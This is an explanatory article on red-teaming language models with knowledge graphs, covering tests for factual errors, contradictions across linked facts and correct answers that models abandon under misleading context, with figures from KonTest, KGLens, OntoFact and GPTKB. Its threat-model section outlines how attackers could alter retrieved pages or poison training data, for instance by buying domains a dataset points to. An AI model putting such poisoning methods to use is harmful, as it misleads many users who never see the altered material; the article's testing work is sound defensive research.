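# Red-teaming language models with knowledge graphs: finding inconsistent and manipulable answers

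## Facts, relations and what the tester is looking for

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, each labelled with a relation, as in "Santiago, capital of, Chile". Search engines, online shops and Wikidata, a large public database maintained by volunteers, all keep facts this way. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before somebody hostile does. Testers who use knowledge graphs to red-team large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use the links to choose questions, to spot answers that cannot all be true, and to guess which correct answers the model would abandon if someone showed it misleading material.

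Knowledge graphs and red-teaming both existed before they were combined. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) trace the phrase "knowledge graph" back to at least 1972 and its modern use to Google's announcement of its own graph in 2012. Red-teaming began in the military and spread to computer security and AI, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. The idea of treating a language model as a store of facts, and testing it against existing databases, dates from 2019, when Fabio Petroni and colleagues turned facts from such databases into sentences with a blank for the model to fill, according to Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*.

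### A graph of five facts

Here is a very small knowledge graph:

- Santiago, capital of, Chile
- Santiago, located in, Chile
- Chile, located in, South America
- Chile, shares border with, Peru
- Lima, capital of, Peru

Each line is a triple: a subject, a relation and an object. The places are the entities, and "capital of", "located in" and "shares border with" are the relations. *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024) formally defines a knowledge graph as a directed, labelled multigraph (E, R, T), where E, R and T are the sets of entities, relations and triples. "Directed" means the order matters, since Chile is not the capital of Santiago. "Multigraph" means two entities may have several links between them, as Santiago and Chile do above. In many graphs the object can also be a plain value, such as a date.

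The five triples don't record what kind of thing Santiago is or what follows from its being in Chile. A graph needs an ontology for that, which sets out the types of thing the graph contains and the rules its relations obey. These relation rules are logical constraints, and *Ontological model identification based on data from heterogeneous sources* (2022) lists transitivity, symmetry and incompatibility among the properties they can express. If "located in" is transitive, then Santiago is in South America, even though that fact isn't in the list. If "shares border with" is symmetric, then Peru borders Chile. In an example with types from Hogan and colleagues, "Santiago is the capital of Chile" and "all capitals are cities" together imply that Santiago is a city.

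W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), the draft of a web standard for this kind of data, defines the two logical notions that the tester needs. One graph entails another if every possible arrangement of the world that makes the first true also makes the second true. A graph is inconsistent if no possible arrangement of the world would make it true. Suppose somebody accepts the second and third triples above but denies that Santiago is in South America. This is a contradiction only if "located in" is transitive, so a tester who starts from a bad rule will find contradictions that do not exist.

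The neighbour facts of a triple are those that share an entity with it, imply it, follow from it, or concern the same subject. For example, "Lima, capital of, Peru" is a neighbour of "Chile, shares border with, Peru" because both involve Peru.

### Reference graphs and answer graphs

A language model contains nothing like the list above. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text well, but it doesn't produce a table of entities. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) point out in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* that models learn from strings of characters and have no stable identifier for the thing a string refers to. "Munich" is both a German city and a 2005 film, and only context shows which one is meant. So when testers talk about a knowledge graph in connection with a model, they mean one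 of two kinds of graph, both outside the model.

A reference graph is an existing knowledge graph, such as Wikidata, that the tester treats as the standard of truth. In *KGLens*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2023) took three graphs from Wikidata, covering countries, basketball teams and films. They had GPT-4 turn the triples into questions and compared ten models' replies with the stored facts. The method can check only facts that the graph contains. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski sampled 1,000 entities that GPT-5.1 had produced and found that 36.8% were missing from Wikidata, but web searches confirmed that about nine in ten of the missing ones were real. A fact's absence from the graph is therefore no evidence that it is false, a principle database researchers call the open world assumption.

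An answer graph consists of what the tested model itself asserts. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a large one from GPT-4.1. They began with a single entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and asked the model for triples about him. A program then picked out the named entities among the objects of those triples, asked the model about each, and repeated the process to a depth of ten layers. Afterwards the researchers merged relations with near-identical labels. The run took 18 days, cost $14,136 and yielded 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. A user can build a smaller graph with the browser tool that Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) present in *GPTKB Studio*. The user supplies a model, a topic and a starting entity and can watch the graph grow.

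An answer graph only approximates what the model would reply, and assembling it can introduce errors. When Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski treated every distinct name as a distinct entity, their graph of GPT-5.1's answers contained 365 members of the Eurozone. After they worked out which names referred to the same thing, 30 remained. The true number is 21. A second model, GPT-5-mini, did the matching, and a hand check of 100 cases where it had matched an unfamiliar name to an existing entity found 9 errors. A contradiction in an answer graph is therefore a lead, which the tester should check by asking the model the questions again.

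### Error, inconsistency and manipulable answer

An error is an answer that disagrees with the facts. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu and colleagues report that a GPT model and a Llama model both gave a birth date for Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that differs from the one in Wikipedia. Errors of this kind seem to be getting rarer. An automated web check judged 19.5% of sampled triples from GPT-4.1 false, while a similar check on the later graph from GPT-5.1 judged 0.5% false and another 1.2% implausible. The later graph also sorts names better, which may account for part of the improvement.

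An inconsistency is a set of answers from one model that cannot all be true. Suppose a model names Anna as Boris's wife but, when asked about Anna, says she never married. Marriage is symmetric, so at least one answer must be false, and the tester can see this without knowing anything about either person. Ghosh and colleagues found that only 16% of the "spouse" triples in the GPT-4.1 graph appeared in both directions. They then asked GPT-4.1 directly for the missing direction in 100 marriages. It gave the right name in 9% of cases, returned nothing in 13% and made something up in the rest. Few of these failures are strict contradictions, however, because an empty reply is only a gap, and a different name may be compatible with the first if the person remarried.

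A manipulable answer is a correct answer that a model changes when given misleading context. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, asked a model which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. It consistently gave the right name, Marcelo Viana, but switched to another Brazilian mathematician, Jacob Palis, when the prompt also contained messages from simulated peers who agreed on Palis. The researchers repeated this with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open-weight Chinese model, had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Under misleading context, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

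A model can have one of these failures without the others. For example, a model that gives the same wrong birth date every time, and calculates the person's age from it, is wrong but consistent. In *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) tested 26 models, all now old, by turning each question into 20 multiple-choice versions and counting how often a model kept its original answer. Larger models were more likely to keep their answers, even wrong ones. Across all 26, models that were more consistent on correct answers also tended to be more consistent on wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.78 in the main setting. The test covers one question at a time, so it measures a narrower kind of consistency than agreement among linked facts, but it does show that a model can consistently give a false answer.

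If a set of answers is genuinely inconsistent, they cannot all be true, so at least one is false. The inconsistency does not show which answers are false, and the one the tester cares about may be right.

A manipulable answer is correct by definition, and the model may also get the neighbouring facts right. Xu and colleagues ranked answers by how reliably each model did so. Misleading peers cut accuracy by 11% to 19%, depending on the model, in the top 35% of that ranking, and by 23% to 29% in the bottom 35%. Getting the neighbouring facts right therefore helps, but a model can get all of them right and still be misled.

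The oracle is the rule or program that decides whether the model has failed a test, and it works differently for each kind of failure. To find errors, it compares the model's reply with a reference graph. To find inconsistencies, it applies relation rules to the model's own answers. To find manipulable answers, it compares replies with and without the misleading context. Every oracle makes mistakes. One kind is a false alarm, where the oracle flags a failure but the model was right or the question was faulty.

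### What the adversary controls

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system. Testers often work in a closed setting with the system's developers. Critics think much current practice falls short of the older military and security tradition. Majumdar and colleagues object that current practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects the systems and people around them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) urges testers to write down a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is and what the attacker can do, and to keep to it.

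A tester of factual answers mainly needs to write down what the adversary can change. The easiest thing to change is the question itself, since anyone with an account can phrase it in a loaded way or paste in false claims before asking it.

An adversary may instead control what the model reads while answering. Many applications fetch documents, web pages or parts of a knowledge graph and add them to the prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. NIST (2025) calls the ability to alter such material "resource control" in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The person asking the question may have no part in the attack and never see the altered material.

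An attacker has the deepest access when they can change the model's training data or its weights. Developers collect training text from across the internet, and NIST describes how an attacker could buy web domains that a published dataset points to and replace their contents. Fine-tuning services and openly available weights let an attacker change the model directly. Poisoning means placing false material in the data a model learns from or in the documents it retrieves.

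The same failure can be trivial or serious depending on the attacker's access to the model. If an attacker can make a model name Jacob Palis only by typing the false claim into their own chat window, the person misled is mostly the attacker. The failure is much more serious if the claim works from a web page that the model retrieves for thousands of other people. A vulnerability is a failure that an adversary can reach, repeat and use to cause harm, and most errors and inconsistencies that a tester finds will not meet that standard without further work.

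### Why relations help

Writing questions by hand to test for all of this takes labour, and the list covers only what its author thought of. Triples, by contrast, can be converted into questions almost mechanically. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a test set of more than 72 million items, which a program made by inserting Wikidata triples into sentence templates. Some items depend on very basic rules, such as the rule that nobody is their own parent, and a rule-checking program verified every contradiction in the set.

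Rules also let the tester check answers when no answer key exists. This matters most for obscure entities, which reference graphs often lack. However, a set of answers that is false but coherent will pass every consistency check.

Relations also help the tester decide what to ask next. *KGLens* assumes that a model which fails on one fact is more likely to fail on related ones, so it raises the priority of the triples around each failure. This matters because every tester has a query budget, a limit on the number or cost of questions, and asking about millions of triples in no particular order would exhaust any budget. Testers can also use neighbour facts to identify answers likely to be manipulable before trying an attack, as Xu and colleagues did with their ranking.

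The tester works in a fixed order. The tester chooses a graph and the relations to test, writes the questions, and decides which facts to ask about first. After removing false alarms, the tester checks whether misleading context, or false material in the sources the model reads or learns from, can change the model's correct answers. Finally, the tester judges which of the remaining failures an adversary could use.

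## Choosing the graph and the relations to test

The tester can take linked facts from an existing reference graph, from the tested model's own answers, or from a second model that writes a few related facts for each fact the tester cares about. This choice largely determines what the test costs and which failures it can find. The tester then needs relations whose rules are strict enough that breaking a rule is a real contradiction.

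### Reference graphs

Wikidata is the largest public reference graph, with about 1.62 billion assertions about 113 million entities, according to *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). DBpedia, which is extracted by software, mainly from Wikipedia, has 75 million assertions about 3.8 million entities. Both are free to download, so the tester pays only for questioning the model. But Ghosh and colleagues report that 38% of Wikidata's entities are scholarly articles and another 7% are astronomical objects. A tester who picked entities at random would use nearly half of the queries on these two categories.

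It makes more sense to test a slice of the graph. In *OntoFact*, Shang, Ke and colleagues used about 637,000 triples from DBpedia and 43,000 from the English version of BIOS, a biomedical graph. They grouped triples by type, such as "person, birthplace, city", and counted a group as failed if the model got more than half of its triples wrong. An early version of ChatGPT failed 51.6% of the DBpedia groups and 36.3% of the biomedical ones. The scoring was harsh, because the model had to accept each true fact and also reject two false versions of it. Asking ChatGPT about every triple in the DBpedia slice took 267 hours.

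The biomedical slice has only 12 relations, compared with 459 in the DBpedia slice. A specialist graph like this suits a tester who already knows which kind of mistake would be harmful. If no such graph exists, building one by hand is expensive. Hu and colleagues cite an estimate of $2 to $6 per triple for manual projects.

Reference graphs can miss whole kinds of facts as well as obscure entities. For example, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, produced 342,000 triples about historical significance and 24,000 about people's hobbies, and Wikidata had no relation for either. Reference graphs also contain mistakes, so a test can flag a correct answer as wrong.

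### Extracting a graph from the model

An answer graph doesn't depend on editors' choices, because the model supplies the entities and relations itself. The crawl that extracts it repeats one request for every new entity, so its wording matters a great deal. Hu and colleagues found that without guidance GPT-4o-mini returned similar numbers of triples for every subject, so they told it to give more for well-known ones. Their run took 27 hours, cost $3,500 including trials, and yielded 101 million triples. An automated web check of a sample confirmed 31% and found 7% false, while most of the rest were plausible but unconfirmed.

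The later run on GPT-5.1 was slower because the program worked out what each name referred to as it went along. Hu and colleagues put a short description of the entity into every request, so that a question about Munich the film would not bring back facts about the city. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each object was a named entity or a plain value. The same text can be either, since "01099" is a postcode in a triple about a district of Dresden and a band in a triple about one of the band's members. For each named entity, the program retrieved the five existing entities with the most similar names, and GPT-5-mini matched one of them, declared the entity new, or abstained. A second check compared new entities with others of exactly the same name, which helped with labels like "Faculty of Law", which more than 300 entities share. The run took 70 days and 47.7 million model calls, cost $6,992,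 and produced 38.4 million triples.

Once the graph exists, one database query can replace thousands of separate prompts. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) lets users query all 38.4 million triples through a web page. A tester could ask for every marriage that the graph records in only one direction, or every person with two birth dates.

Most testers need a graph of only some topics. Giordano and Razniewski restricted each crawl to a single topic in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025). With GPT-4.1-mini, a crawl on ancient Babylon took about three hours and produced roughly 1,670 entities and 11,700 triples. The whole study, which had dozens of runs, cost about $80 in OpenAI charges.

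Some crawls never finish. A crawl of Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, was still running after 96 hours and had produced 2.5 million triples. It was meant to cover Babylon but had drifted as far as Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. Crawls of GPT-4.1-mini also failed to finish when the prompts were in Italian, German or French, apparently because the model kept generating longer names for things it had already listed. The browser tool from Giordano and colleagues therefore lets the user cap the number of entities, the depth, the running time and the cost. In their tests, working out what names refer to took about eight times as many calls per triple, and only 78% of a sample of 61 merges were correct. When the topic is small enough, a tester should check the merges by hand.

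An answer graph cannot expose a false answer that the model gives consistently. It also leaves out many answers the model would give if asked directly. When Giordano and Razniewski repeated the Babylon crawl ten times with identical settings, the graph's size barely changed, but any two runs had only about a third of their entity names in common. Part of the difference is wording, since "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" count as different names. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. In 52 replies there were about 21 triples each, while another 32 replies averaged 38 triples. A missing triple may therefore mean only that the model gave a short answer that time.

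### Neighbour facts from a second model

If the tester has a short list of facts that matter, such as the doses in a drug leaflet or the officers of a company, and no graph covers them, the tester can give each fact to a second model and ask it to write several related facts with their answers. The ranking by Xu and colleagues used similar neighbour facts.

This takes little work, perhaps one call per fact. The tester should read the results before using them, because the second model makes mistakes too. In a hand check of 200 triples from the GPT-5.1 graph, Hu and colleagues judged 94.5% true and 2% false, with the rest in between. A model of similar quality would probably produce a few bad neighbour facts per hundred. Shared errors are a harder problem. Both models learned from much the same web text, so the second may repeat the first one's error, and the neighbours will then appear to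 support a false answer. The method also finds nothing outside the neighbourhoods the tester picked.

### Seven relation rules

The tester needs rules that connect the facts, whatever their source. Below, r(x, y) means that x stands in relation r to y, and p is any statement.

| Rule | Formal statement | Example relation | Answers that cannot all be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | If r(x, y), then r(y, x) | shares border with | Chile borders Peru. Peru does not border Chile. |
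| Inverse | r(x, y) exactly when s(y, x) | parent company of / subsidiary of | Alphabet is Google's parent company. Google is not a subsidiary of Alphabet. |
| Transitivity | If r(x, y) and r(y, z), then r(x, z) | located in | Kyoto is in Japan. Japan is in Asia. Kyoto is not in Asia. |
| Composition | If r(x, y) and s(y, z), then t(x, z) | has mother, has brother / has uncle | Anna's mother is Clara. Clara's brother is David. David is not Anna's uncle. |
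| Single value | If r(x, y) and r(x, z), then y = z | date of birth | Clara was born in 1950. Clara was born in 1952. |
| Disjoint types | If x is an A, then x is not a B | river / person | The Elbe is a river. The Elbe is a person. |
| Negation | Exactly one of p and not-p is true | any | An albatross is an organism. An albatross is not an organism. |

The albatross example is a real case reported in *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025). Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. The survey also describes an older question-answering model, Macaw, which agreed that a magpie is a bird and that a bird has wings but denied that a magpie has wings. Cheng, Li and colleagues class this as a failure of transitivity, but in the terms of the table it is a failure of composition,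 because "is a" and "has" are different relations.

The single-value and disjoint-type rules depend on knowing when two names mean the same thing. The GPT-4o-mini graph had five separate entries for the river Elbe, under names such as "River Elbe" and "Elbe River". Three gave its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km, but the single-value rule can't catch this disagreement until the entries are merged. Merging too freely creates false violations. A graph that treats Munich the city and *Munich* the film as one entity will break the disjoint-type rule even if the model's answers were correct.

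Composition is in theory the most powerful rule, because it can connect any two relations that share an entity, but few facts have a second path through the graph that can be used to check them.

### Inconsistencies in concept hierarchies

Rules about kinds of things deserve separate treatment, because businesses write policies in terms of kinds. Uceda-Sosa, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs*, took a small hierarchy of medical specialists from Wikidata, in which a paediatric surgeon is a surgeon and a surgeon is a medical specialist. They tested four rules:

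- Every member of a narrower kind belongs to the broader kind.
- The broader kind also has members outside the narrower one, so not every surgeon is a paediatric surgeon.
- The "is a kind of" relation is transitive.
- A narrower kind inherits the properties of the broader one. If all medical specialists need board certification, so do surgeons.

A program turned the hierarchy into 119 clusters of yes/no questions. Within each cluster, the answers should all be "yes" or all be "no", so a mixture counts as an inconsistency. Nine older open models gave mixed answers in 9% to 41% of clusters. Almost every cluster got at least one correct answer, so the models had rarely missed the facts altogether. Mixed answers were most common in the inheritance clusters, at 36% to 55%. There were only 11 of these clusters, so 36% is four clusters.

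Some of this is sensitivity to wording. Many clusters contain four versions of the same question, for example "Is a surgeon a medical specialist?" and "Is every surgeon a medical specialist?", so a model that hedged on one version could fail the cluster. But the inconsistency could still matter in practice. The researchers also wrote ten short policies, such as a rule that only paediatric surgeons may operate on patients under 18, and asked which specialists each policy covered. The most consistent model gave inconsistent answers on four of the ten. Adding the missed facts to the prompt cut the share of inconsistent clusters in the medical hierarchy to between 5% and 14%. In a smaller test on finance, doing the same made five of the nine models slightly worse.

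Testers who copy this method should keep "instance of" separate from "subclass of". Uceda-Sosa and colleagues merged the two, which caused no obvious problems with surgeons, but merging them can produce nonsense. For example, Rex is an instance of dog and dog is an instance of species, but Rex is not a species.

### The reversal curse

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a failure they named the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". If the fact appears in the training text only as "Anna's husband is Boris", the model may be unable to name Boris's wife.

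The problem persists in models released after 2023. In the GPT-4o-mini graph, only 6,000 of 61,000 "parent company" triples had a matching "subsidiary" triple, and only 8,000 of 318,000 "spouse" triples (2.5%) were symmetric. In the later GPT-4.1 graph, 16% of "spouse" triples were symmetric, which may reflect a better model, a different crawl, or both. Short replies could account for many of the missing links. Ghosh and colleagues questioned GPT-4.1 directly, which gives stronger evidence that it could not retrieve the facts. But they asked only about marriages whose reverse was already missing from the graph, so their results do not show how often it succeeds on marriages in general. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and testers working with a newer model should measure the effect again.

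### Why learning one fact need not carry over to others

A database can store a marriage as one record and look it up by either spouse. A language model has no such record, only weights that training adjusted in many small steps. A step that teaches the model one fact may not teach it the consequences of that fact, depending on how the weights encode them.

In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) worked out what is needed for the consequences to follow automatically. They used relation algebra, a branch of logic for building new relations from existing ones. Three of its operations match rules in the table: negation, composition and converse. The converse swaps subject and object, so "parent of" becomes "child of".

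Suppose the model gives each statement q a score, such as the logarithm of its probability. The gradient of that score with respect to the weights, written φ(q), is the direction of weight change that raises the score fastest. A small change Δθ to the weights changes the score by approximately the inner product of φ(q) and Δθ. A statement and its converse must therefore have the same gradient if their scores are to change equally under every such change. For the negation's score always to fall by as much as the original's rises, its gradient must be the opposite, φ(not-q) = −φ(q).

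The researchers measured the gradients of facts and their negations in two Qwen3 models and one Olmo3 model, all with open weights. The cosine similarity between the gradients of a fact and its negation was about +0.85, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. A small update that makes a model more confident of a fact will therefore typically make it more confident of the negation too.

They also proved that a model could in principle satisfy the conditions for negation and the converse, if its gradients kept information about the pair of entities separate from information about the relation. Composition is harder to satisfy. In the simplest case it means joining two statements with "and", as in "Anna's mother is Clara, and Clara's brother is David." Suppose a function F takes the gradients of two statements and returns the gradient of their conjunction. Let u be the gradient of the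 statement p.

1. "p and p" means the same as p, so F(u, u) = u.
2. "Not-p and not-p" means the same as not-p, so F(−u, −u) = −u.
3. If F is linear in each of its two inputs, the minus signs cancel, so F(−u, −u) = F(u, u) = u.
4. Therefore u = −u, which is possible only if u is zero.

A zero gradient means no small update could change the model's score for p. No useful model can meet all these conditions at once.

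The proof's weak point is that its conditions must hold for every possible small change to the weights, and that step 3 assumes conjunction respects the linear structure of the gradients. Real training takes many steps, over which the gradients change, and often includes text that states a fact in both directions. Chang and colleagues accept that a model failing their conditions may still learn the consequences; they show only that small updates do not guarantee it. A model may also work out a consequence while answering, if it recalls the facts it needs. A correct answer to the original question is therefore poor evidence about its converse, negation or compositions, and the tester needs a separate question for each.

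### Relations to leave out

The GPT-5.1 graph has 207,633 distinct relations, and most are useless for this work. Some, like "distanceToDresden", have another entity built into the name, so no general rule applies to them. Others, like "notable for", are matters of opinion, so two different answers rarely conflict. The tester is better off with a short list of relations whose rules somebody has checked by hand.

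A red team should first remove trivial links from the graph, because a failure on them would rarely matter. The most common relation in the GPT-4.1 graph is "instance of", with 6.6 million triples, many of which record only that somebody is a person. The graph also has 37,338 triples whose relation is "logo" and whose object is the name of an image file.

When a relation has hundreds of correct objects, a tester can't fault a model for leaving one out of a list. A country has millions of nationals, for example, so omitting Boris from a list of Americans isn't evidence of an error. The tester can still use the relation by asking a yes/no question instead, such as "Is Boris American?"

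Facts that change with time are the most likely to mislead a tester, because two different answers can both be right for different dates. Spouses, chief executives and populations all change, and a model has little information about events after its training data ends. In the GPT-4o-mini graph, mentions of years drop sharply after 2023. The tense of a question can also affect the answer. Shang and colleagues found that ChatGPT confirmed that the musician Alex Neri "was" a member of the band Planet Funk but declined to answer when the question used "is". The tester can put a date in the question or stick to facts that do not change, such as dates of birth. Composing relations needs particular care, because facts from different dates can combine into a false one. For example, Immanuel Kant was born in Königsberg, which is now in Russia, but he was not born in Russia.

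## Writing the questions and detecting contradictions

Once the tester has chosen a graph and a few relations, a program can write the questions from the triples. Yes/no questions are the simplest choice, because a program can compare the answers without interpreting them. *Knowledge-based Consistency Testing of Large Language Models* (Rajan, Soremekun and Chattopadhyay, 2024) describes KonTest, a tool that works this way. The four models tested all date from 2023 and are obsolete, so their error rates are only of historical interest, but the procedure would work on any current model.

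### How KonTest works

1. **Build a graph.** The researchers took facts from Wikidata in two domains. For places, they began with the ten countries with the highest GDP per person and worked down to smaller and smaller administrative divisions. For music, they began with 200 popular acts and added their albums and the songs on them.
2. **Extract paths.** A path runs from an entity at the edge of the graph to one of the starting points. Call it A → B → C, where A might be a district, B its province and C the country. The researchers picked 50 end points at random in each domain and took the full path from each.
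3. **Write two equivalent questions for each pair of entities.** For A and B these might be "Is A located in B?" and "Is there an A in B?" The program does the same for B and C and for A and C, so a path of three entities gives six questions. Two sentence templates were enough for the whole places domain.
4. **Ask them separately and in sequence.** Each question goes to the model in a fresh conversation. The program then puts both versions into one conversation, and repeats this with the order reversed. The prompt tells the model to answer yes or no, and the program discards any reply that begins with another word.
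5. **Check that equivalent questions agree.** The program makes five comparisons for each link. One is between the two fresh conversations, two are within the shared conversations, and two are between an answer given alone and an answer given second in a shared conversation.
6. **Check the chains.** The program builds an answer graph with an arrow for every "yes". If there are arrows from A to B and from B to C but none from A to C, it records a failure.

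In the places domain, the chain check applies transitivity. In the music domain, it applies composition, so if a song is on an album and the album is by an artist, the song is by that artist. The check assumes that the relation keeps the same meaning along the whole path. This is doubtful in the paper's example, the village of Kinawley in Ulster, because Ulster spans a border.

### What KonTest found

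The models failed 1,784 of 8,482 valid equivalence tests (21.0%) and 133 of 1,501 valid chain tests (8.9%).

| Model | Places: equivalence | Places: chain | Music: equivalence | Music: chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon (7B) | 17.1% | 9.4% | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 11.0% | 13.7% | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.2% | 5.8% | 24.8% | 5.2% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 26.3% | 10.1% | 29.6% | 9.4% |

The 21.0% is a share of comparisons, not of facts. There were only 440 links, each with five comparisons per model, so one link that a model was uncertain about could produce several failures.

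The chain rate probably understates how often the models contradict themselves. A model can fail a chain test only if it affirms both of the first two links, but the totals also include chains where it denied one of them. GPT-3.5 denied far more true links about places than Gemini did, yet both have the same number of valid chain tests. GPT-3.5's low chain rate may therefore reflect how rarely it affirmed both links. Anyone who repeats the experiment should report failures as a share of the chains whose first two links the model affirmed.

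Rajan and colleagues compared 1,330 errors across the four models. Of these, 874 (65.7%) occurred in only one model and 15 (1.1%) occurred in all four. Contradictions found in one model thus do not reliably predict those in another, so the tester has to run the questions again whenever the model changes.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 write questions from the same facts, after showing it three examples. Its questions exposed an error in 17.5% of tests on the other three models, compared with 16.8% for the templates. The difference is too small to matter, and GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote nonsense, such as asking whether the County of Capellen is in the County of Capellen. Templates are cheaper and more predictable when there are only a few relations. With hundreds of relations, writing templates by hand becomes tedious, and a stronger model can write the questions instead. KGLens used GPT-4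 for this, and human annotators found the intent clear in 97.7% of a sample of 300 questions.

### Models that answer yes too often

In KonTest, Rajan and colleagues asked only about true facts because a link missing from Wikidata is not necessarily false. But if the right answer is always "yes", a model can do well by agreeing with everything.

This seems to have happened with Falcon. Rajan and colleagues measured each model's knowledge gap, the share of true links it denied under both wordings. In the places domain, Falcon had the smallest gap, at 3.1%, compared with 13.6% for Gemini and 29.6% for GPT-3.5, a much larger model than Falcon. They attribute Falcon's result to its tendency to answer yes whatever the question. Requiring a denial under both wordings also helped Falcon. It denied 4.1% of the links under one wording and 31.6% under the harder one, where Gemini denied fewer, at 24.1%.

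The consistency checks have the same weakness. A model could pass all of them without knowing anything. If it always answered "yes", its answers to equivalent questions would agree, and it would affirm the third link of every chain. A model that always answered "no" would also pass, since a chain only reveals a contradiction when the model affirms the first two links and denies the third.

KonTest's proposed repair is also hard to judge for this reason. The researchers combined the four models' answers in a vote that gave more weight to the more consistent models. Across three wordings, the combined answer missed 185 true links, compared with 274 for the average single model. But the test had no false links, so it can't show whether the vote improved accuracy or only produced more yeses.

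Some models have the opposite bias. *ERBench* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested six models that are now old on facts from ordinary databases. A basic question asked whether a film with a given year, star and director existed, and the right answer was yes. A negated version asked whether it was true that no such film existed, and the right answer was no. On films that each model had claimed to know, GPT-3.5 got 85% of the basic questions right but only 6% of the negated ones. Llama 2 70B got 5% of the basic questions right and all of the negated ones, because it answered "no" to nearly everything. Both models scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions about films.

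A tester who used only the basic questions would have concluded that GPT-3.5 had learned a lot about films and Llama 2 almost nothing. Using only the negated questions would have reversed the ranking.

### False questions as a control

The usual remedy is to ask about false facts as well. In KGLens, Zheng and colleagues gave each yes/no question an even chance of being true or false, so a model that always answers "yes" scores about 50%, the same as guessing. To write a false question, their program kept the subject and the relation but replaced the object with another that Wikidata lists for that relation, excluding any that are correct for that subject. For the capital of Chile, it might pick Lima, but it would not pick something that isn't a capital, which a model could reject without knowing any geography.

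The control depends on Wikidata listing all the correct objects. If a person holds two nationalities and Wikidata records only one, the program may treat the other as false and mark a correct "yes" as an error. This is much less likely with single-value relations, such as date of birth.

Refusals should be counted separately from wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues counted them as wrong, and GPT-3.5 scored 58.0% on yes/no questions about basketball, slightly below Babbage-002, an older model that did little better than guessing. GPT-3.5 had often declined to answer when it lacked confidence. Oh and colleagues let models answer "unsure" and reported those answers separately, which is fairer and more useful to a red team, because a refusal doesn't mislead anyone.

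OntoFact has a stricter control. Shang and colleagues asked three questions about every fact:

- **A meaningless object:** Was Allegheny Forest located in N/A?
- **A wrong object of the right type:** Was Allegheny Forest located in California?
- **The true object:** Was Allegheny Forest located in Pennsylvania?

The model passes only if it answers no, no and yes. OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, answered yes to all three. A model that gives the same answer every time can never pass, and one that answers at random passes one time in eight. Using two false questions instead of one raised the measured error rate by 13% on average across 32 models and five graphs, which suggests that many lucky guesses pass when there is only one false question.

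KGLens's method is good enough for comparing models, since the lucky guesses roughly cancel out over thousands of questions. OntoFact's method takes up to three times as many queries but judges each fact more reliably. A red team generally wants a list of specific failures, so it should use OntoFact's method at least for the facts it intends to report. The same idea would fix KonTest's method. For each link in a chain, the tester could add a false link of the same type and ignore any chain in which the model affirms the false one.

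The instructions can also push a model towards one answer. In an example from Shang and colleagues, a model agreed that LeBron James was born in Akron when told to answer "with yes or no", but denied it when told to answer "with no or yes". They found this common among models with up to 13 billion parameters and removed the phrase from their prompts. KonTest's prompt contained "yes or no", and two of the models it tested were in that size range. Testers who need the phrase can use each order for half of the questions.

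### Choosing a question format

Yes/no questions are easy to score, but their answers are easy to guess. FactChecker, a tool that Wang (2024) describes in *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, generates several types of question from the same triples. Its successor, HalluHunter, uses three. From the triple "Napoleon, native language, Corsican", it can generate a yes/no question about whether Corsican was Napoleon's native language, a multiple-choice question with four languages, or an open question about what his native language was. *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (2024, later revised to cover 2025 models) reports HalluHunter's results on nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Open questions were the hardest, with an average accuracy of 37.4%.

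An open question works only if the tester knows all the right answers. HalluHunter asks one only when the graph gives the subject a single object for that relation, so it would ask for the capital of China but not for "the city of China". KGLens, by Zheng and colleagues, can ask an open question if the entity has fewer than ten outgoing links, and it tells the model to list every correct answer. With ten or more links, it uses a yes/no question. When half of the questions could be open, GPT-4's score on the countries graph fell from 84.8% to 74.1%.

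HalluHunter's rule suits contradiction testing better. A model asked twice where Barack Obama studied might answer Harvard once and Columbia the other time. Both answers are correct, but a program that accepts only one answer will report a false contradiction. Shared names can cause the same problem, since there is a Waterloo in Ontario and another in Iowa. KGLens adds an entity's alternative names to the question, which helps when one of them includes the province or state.

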